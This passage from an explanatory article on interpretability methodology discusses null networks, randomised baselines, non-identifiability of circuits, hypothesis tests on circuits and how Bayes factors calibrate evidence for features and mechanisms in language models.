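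Suppose a method never reports features that aren't there. At a recovery rate of 99.9%, a failed search is 1,000 times as likely if the feature is absent as if it is present. At 8%, it is only 1.1 times as likely. A researcher who calibrated TopK on equally common features would badly overestimate how strongly a failed search suggests that a rare feature is absent. Korznikov and colleagues add that earlier artificial tests made recovery easier than it is in practice because they typically used about two features per dimension, compared with 32 in theirs.

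### Dead salmon and randomised networks

In 2009, neuroscientists placed a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis of the time, which did not correct for the number of tests, found parts of its brain whose activity significantly predicted the photographs' emotional content. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, a position paper from December 2025 that has since been revised, describes similar results in AI research. For its demonstration, researchers gave the language model BERT random weights and fed it 300 sentences from film reviews. They averaged each layer's activations over the words of a sentence and tested whether the main directions of variation correlated with positive or negative sentiment. Some correlations had p-values below 0.05. A probe, which is a simple classifier trained on the activations, also predicted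 sentiment better than chance, even though the network itself was untrained.

The researchers expect a correction for multiple tests to remove the correlations, since 1,000 tests with no real correlation produce about 50 p-values below 0.05. The probe's success is harder to dismiss. Random layers preserve a good deal of information about which words a sentence contains, and words such as "awful" reveal its sentiment. The paper therefore recommends comparing a result with null networks instead of with chance. The researcher runs the same analysis on B randomised networks and calculates

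p = (1 + number of null networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

With 1,000 sentences and 100 randomised networks, sentiment probes on every layer of the trained BERT clearly beat guessing, but no layer did significantly better than the randomised networks. Beating guessing is therefore almost worthless as evidence that training created the information, because probes on untrained networks do it too. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, since its advantage grew in the later layers and the test may have lacked the power to confirm it. When the probes predicted parts of speech, the middle layers did beat the randomised networks.

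To turn a p-value from null networks into a posterior, a researcher also needs a base rate and the share of real mechanisms that pass, neither of which null networks can provide. With 100 null networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, and the bound that Sellke and colleagues derived limits the Bayes factor at that value to about 8. With 20 networks, the limit is about 2.5.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, used randomised networks as a null to test a popular score for sparse autoencoder features. To compute the score, a language model writes an explanation of a feature from examples, and a language model then uses the explanation to judge whether the right words are marked in other examples. For the largest model tested, Pythia-6.9B, the scores of features from trained and randomised networks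 overlapped, so a high score is weak evidence that training produced the feature. The range of vocabulary items a feature responds to separated the networks better. Features from randomised networks tended to respond to one or a few items, whereas features from later layers of the trained network responded to a wider range.

Korznikov and colleagues found a similar problem when they randomised parts of the autoencoder instead of the language model. Their partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 for how well explanations fit, and fully trained ones scored 0.90. For editing specific facts, the scores were 0.73 and 0.72 respectively. One of the random versions could still learn something, because its feature directions were free to turn up to about 37 degrees from their random starting points.

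### When a randomised network is the wrong null

A high score in a randomised network is a false alarm only for some claims. If a feature in such a network responds to the word "salmon" and its explanation reads "the word salmon", the explanation is correct, but the claim that training produced the feature is false.

Similarly, deleting a neuron from a randomised network usually changes its output. The network has no learned mechanisms, but its components still have effects, so it cannot show how often a component without an effect gets a high score. The bank's reviewer needs the model with the address weights set to zero rather than a fully randomised one.

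*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists several alternative nulls, including randomising one block of the network, rotating the activations at random, shuffling the labels and using partly trained versions of the model. Its test on place locations shows why the choice matters. A probe predicted about 45% of the variance in latitude and longitude from Pythia-160M's word representations before any later layer had processed them, roughly 100 standard deviations better than guessing. Beating guessing is therefore poor evidence that the later layers compute location. A stricter null kept the trained word representations and randomised the layers above them, which lowered the figure to about 38% by the last layer. The trained network's final layers beat this null by about 25 standard deviations, so they do seem to add something.

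### Which failures can a better posterior repair?

The paper separates four kinds of failure that researchers often group together as "fragility". A better posterior helps with some of them.

| Failure | Example | What a better posterior can do |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | Scores change with the random seed, or nobody corrects for 1,000 tests | Account for it with the standard error and the base rate |
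| Misspecification | A straight line fitted to x₁x₂ | Widen to reflect the misfit, but not improve the fit |
| Mismatch between quantity and claim | A probe can read sentiment from a layer, and the researcher claims that the network uses it | Correct for it if known cases show how often the two disagree |
| Non-identifiability | Several incompatible explanations fit equally well | Show the ambiguity, but not resolve it |

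The paper regards non-identifiability as the deepest of these problems and illustrates it with a tiny network. The input x is 0 or 1, components A and B both copy it, and the output is 1 if either component is 1. To test a circuit, a researcher keeps its components, sets the others to zero and compares the output with that of the full network. The circuits {A}, {B} and {A, B} all reproduce the output perfectly. The data are equally probable under each, so the likelihoods cancel:

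P({A} | data) / P({B} | data) = P({A}) / P({B})

More data of the same kind never change this ratio. If the three circuits start with equal probabilities, each stays at one-third however many observations are made. A preference for small circuits lowers the probability of {A, B}, but it does not favor {A} over {B}, because swapping A and B leaves the network unchanged. A researcher who starts 90% sure of {A} stays 90% sure, and readers could easily mistake that prior for a finding.

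A different intervention resolves the ambiguity. If x is 0 and the researcher sets A to 1, the network's output becomes 1. The circuit {B} omits A, so it wrongly predicts 0. Setting B to 1 rules out {A} in the same way, so two runs leave only {A, B}. But in a large network, researchers don't know in advance which interventions will separate the candidates. The paper suggests using the posterior to choose the interventions that would reduce the uncertainty most.

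The effect of a stated intervention is not ambiguous in this way. In the example, deleting A alone changes nothing, and deleting both components fixes the output at 0. The ambiguity arises when a researcher then claims that the behaviour is located in A. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes the same distinction for causal methods generally.

Some researchers reply that simplicity should settle such cases, as it often does in science. The paper treats simplicity as a legitimate prior but notes that many incompatible circuits can remain even among the smallest that fit.

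### Hypothesis tests on six circuits

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) is an early example of testing circuits against explicit alternatives. It examined two circuits compiled with Tracr and four that researchers had discovered in trained transformers. Two of the discovered circuits came from GPT-2 small, for the recipient and year tasks described earlier. The other two came from toy models, one for continuing a repeated sequence ("induction") and one for predicting the next variable name in Python documentation ("docstring").

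Three strict tests represent an ideal circuit:

- Equivalence: the circuit and the full model should outperform each other about equally often. The tolerance was 40% to 60% of inputs.
- Independence: once the circuit is removed, the performance of what remains should be statistically independent of the full model's performance.
- Minimality: every connection should matter. The researchers added random paths to the circuit, measured how much removing one of the added connections changed performance, and used these changes as the reference for the circuit's own connections.

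| Test | Compiled circuits | Induction | Recipient | Year | Docstring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Independence | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Minimality | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Unclear |

The docstring result is unclear because the main text reports a pass on minimality, but an appendix reports that fewer than half of the connections differ significantly from the reference. The compiled circuits pass the equivalence test by design because their outputs are identical to the full model's.

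The discovered circuits failed the equivalence test by a wide margin, outperforming the full model on only 3% to 24% of inputs. But the test counts only how often each does better, so a circuit that is always very slightly worse would also fail. Minimality failures are more informative for improving a circuit. Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the connections in the year circuit and about a fifth of those in the recipient circuit with little loss.

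A pass is weaker evidence than it appears, because a circuit passes when the test fails to reject the null hypothesis. The induction circuit passed the independence test with p = 0.669 on a dataset of 40 text sequences. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how often the equivalence and independence tests miss a real defect. If a sound circuit passes 95% of the time and a defective one 50%, a pass has a Bayes factor of only 1.9. Two compiled circuits give a rough idea of how often sound circuits pass, but no information about how often defective ones do.

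Two more flexible tests compare the circuit with 100 random circuits. To pass the sufficiency test, the circuit must reproduce the model's behaviour significantly better than 90% of them, which in practice means beating at least 96 of the 100. The induction and docstring circuits passed against random circuits containing 30% of the model, and the recipient and year circuits passed against random circuits containing 90% of it.

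The last result is less impressive than it sounds. If a task needs 50 particular connections, a random circuit that keeps each connection with 90% probability will keep all 50 only about 0.5% of the time.

A circuit passes the partial necessity test if removing it does more damage than removing a random circuit of the same size. All four discovered circuits passed when the random circuits came from the rest of the model, but the docstring circuit failed when they could come from anywhere. On the recipient and year tasks, removing the circuit did more damage than removing the entire model when the researchers replaced activations with those from an altered prompt, but not when they set activations to zero. They conclude that the damage from removal is not enough to judge a circuit.

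### Later circuit tests

More recent studies also use random circuits as a baseline. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) looks for the circuit that distinguishes living from non-living things in four models. When the discovered circuits were just large enough to reach 85% faithfulness, random circuits of the same size scored about 86 to 94 percentage points lower. Three searches on different samples found circuits with an overlap of 0.8 to 1.0. But random circuits can score above zero. *Query Circuits* (2025) reports scores of about 0.1 to 0.2 for them on two sets of multiple-choice questions, so a score of 0.2 there would be no evidence of a real circuit.

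Random circuits are also an easy comparison to beat. Li and Subramani matched each random set of components to the circuit in size and type, then measured the loss of accuracy on 200 held-out examples. On five of six tasks, removing the circuit of attention heads and processing blocks reduced accuracy clearly more than removing the random set. But removing another task's circuit reduced accuracy nearly as much as removing the task's own, with a difference of 0.7 percentage points for one attribution method and 5.4 points for another. The results are therefore good evidence that a circuit's components matter, but not that they are specific to its task.

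### Held-out interventions

Researchers can check the stated probabilities by intervening on the model under study, which doesn't require building realistic planted effects or choosing a null network. They split the interventions at random, use one part to estimate the prior and the noise model, and check the resulting probabilities against the other.

A probability has to be checked against the held-out intervention it refers to. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show how much this matters for circuits in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* They used ten InterpBench models and four published circuits, and made alternative circuits of the same size by swapping components. For each pair of circuits, they tested whether the one with the better faithfulness score, based on how closely its output probabilities matched the full model's, also agreed more often with the model's answers on 100 new prompts.

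When the removed connections were replaced with activations from other prompts, the worse of two alternative circuits scored higher in 0.7% to 16.3% of pairs, depending on the task. When they were replaced with zeros, the worse circuit scored higher in 53% of pairs on the year task and 70% on two InterpBench tasks, so a higher score was evidence that a circuit was the worse one. Among circuits found by four automatic discovery methods, the worse circuit scored higher in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs on the four published tasks, even with activations from other prompts. The Bayes factor for the higher-scoring circuit being the better one is therefore at most 6.6 for the best of these methods and 3.1 for the worst.

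Geng and colleagues attribute many of these errors to the replacement itself, which gives the remaining components inputs they would not normally receive. Restoring some of the original signals reversed 96 of the 100 errors they selected for this test. However, their standard for the better circuit also relies on replacing activations, so it measures the mechanism only indirectly. Some circuits also differed by less than one percentage point, which is too little to measure reliably with 100 prompts, although more than 1,400 of the errors involved a difference of at least five points.

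Interventions can also check claims about what a feature means. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, describe a feature that makes a model write words associated with reputation but has no simple description in terms of the text that activates it. Their intervention score compares text i, written while the researcher manipulates the feature, with ordinary text g, and asks a second language model how probable the interpretation z is after reading each:

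S = average of [log p(z | i) − log p(z | g)]

If S is 0.7, the interpretation is typically about twice as probable after the manipulated text. This probability comes from the second model and needs its own calibration. Paulo and colleagues also warn that a strong enough manipulation makes the model produce the same output every time. Such output is trivial to describe, so comparisons should keep the strength of the manipulation fixed.

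### Does calibration carry over to another model?

A calibration check on a small model takes less compute, but it may not apply to a larger one. Heap and colleagues found that randomised networks had relatively low explanation scores in small models such as Pythia-70M, and that the gap between trained and randomised networks narrowed as the models grew. A researcher who counted nulls only in the small model would therefore overestimate how strongly a high score in the large model indicates a real feature. For example, if 80% of real features pass a cut-off in both models, but 10% of nulls pass in the small model and 60% in the large one, the Bayes factor is 8 in the small model and 1.3 in the large one. With a base rate of 2%, the probability that a passing feature is real is 14% in the small model and 2.6% in the large one.

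Intervening on a modest number of features in the larger model would reveal the error. Of 100 randomly chosen features that passed, about 14 should have the effect if the Bayes factor is 8, and about 3 if it is 1.3.
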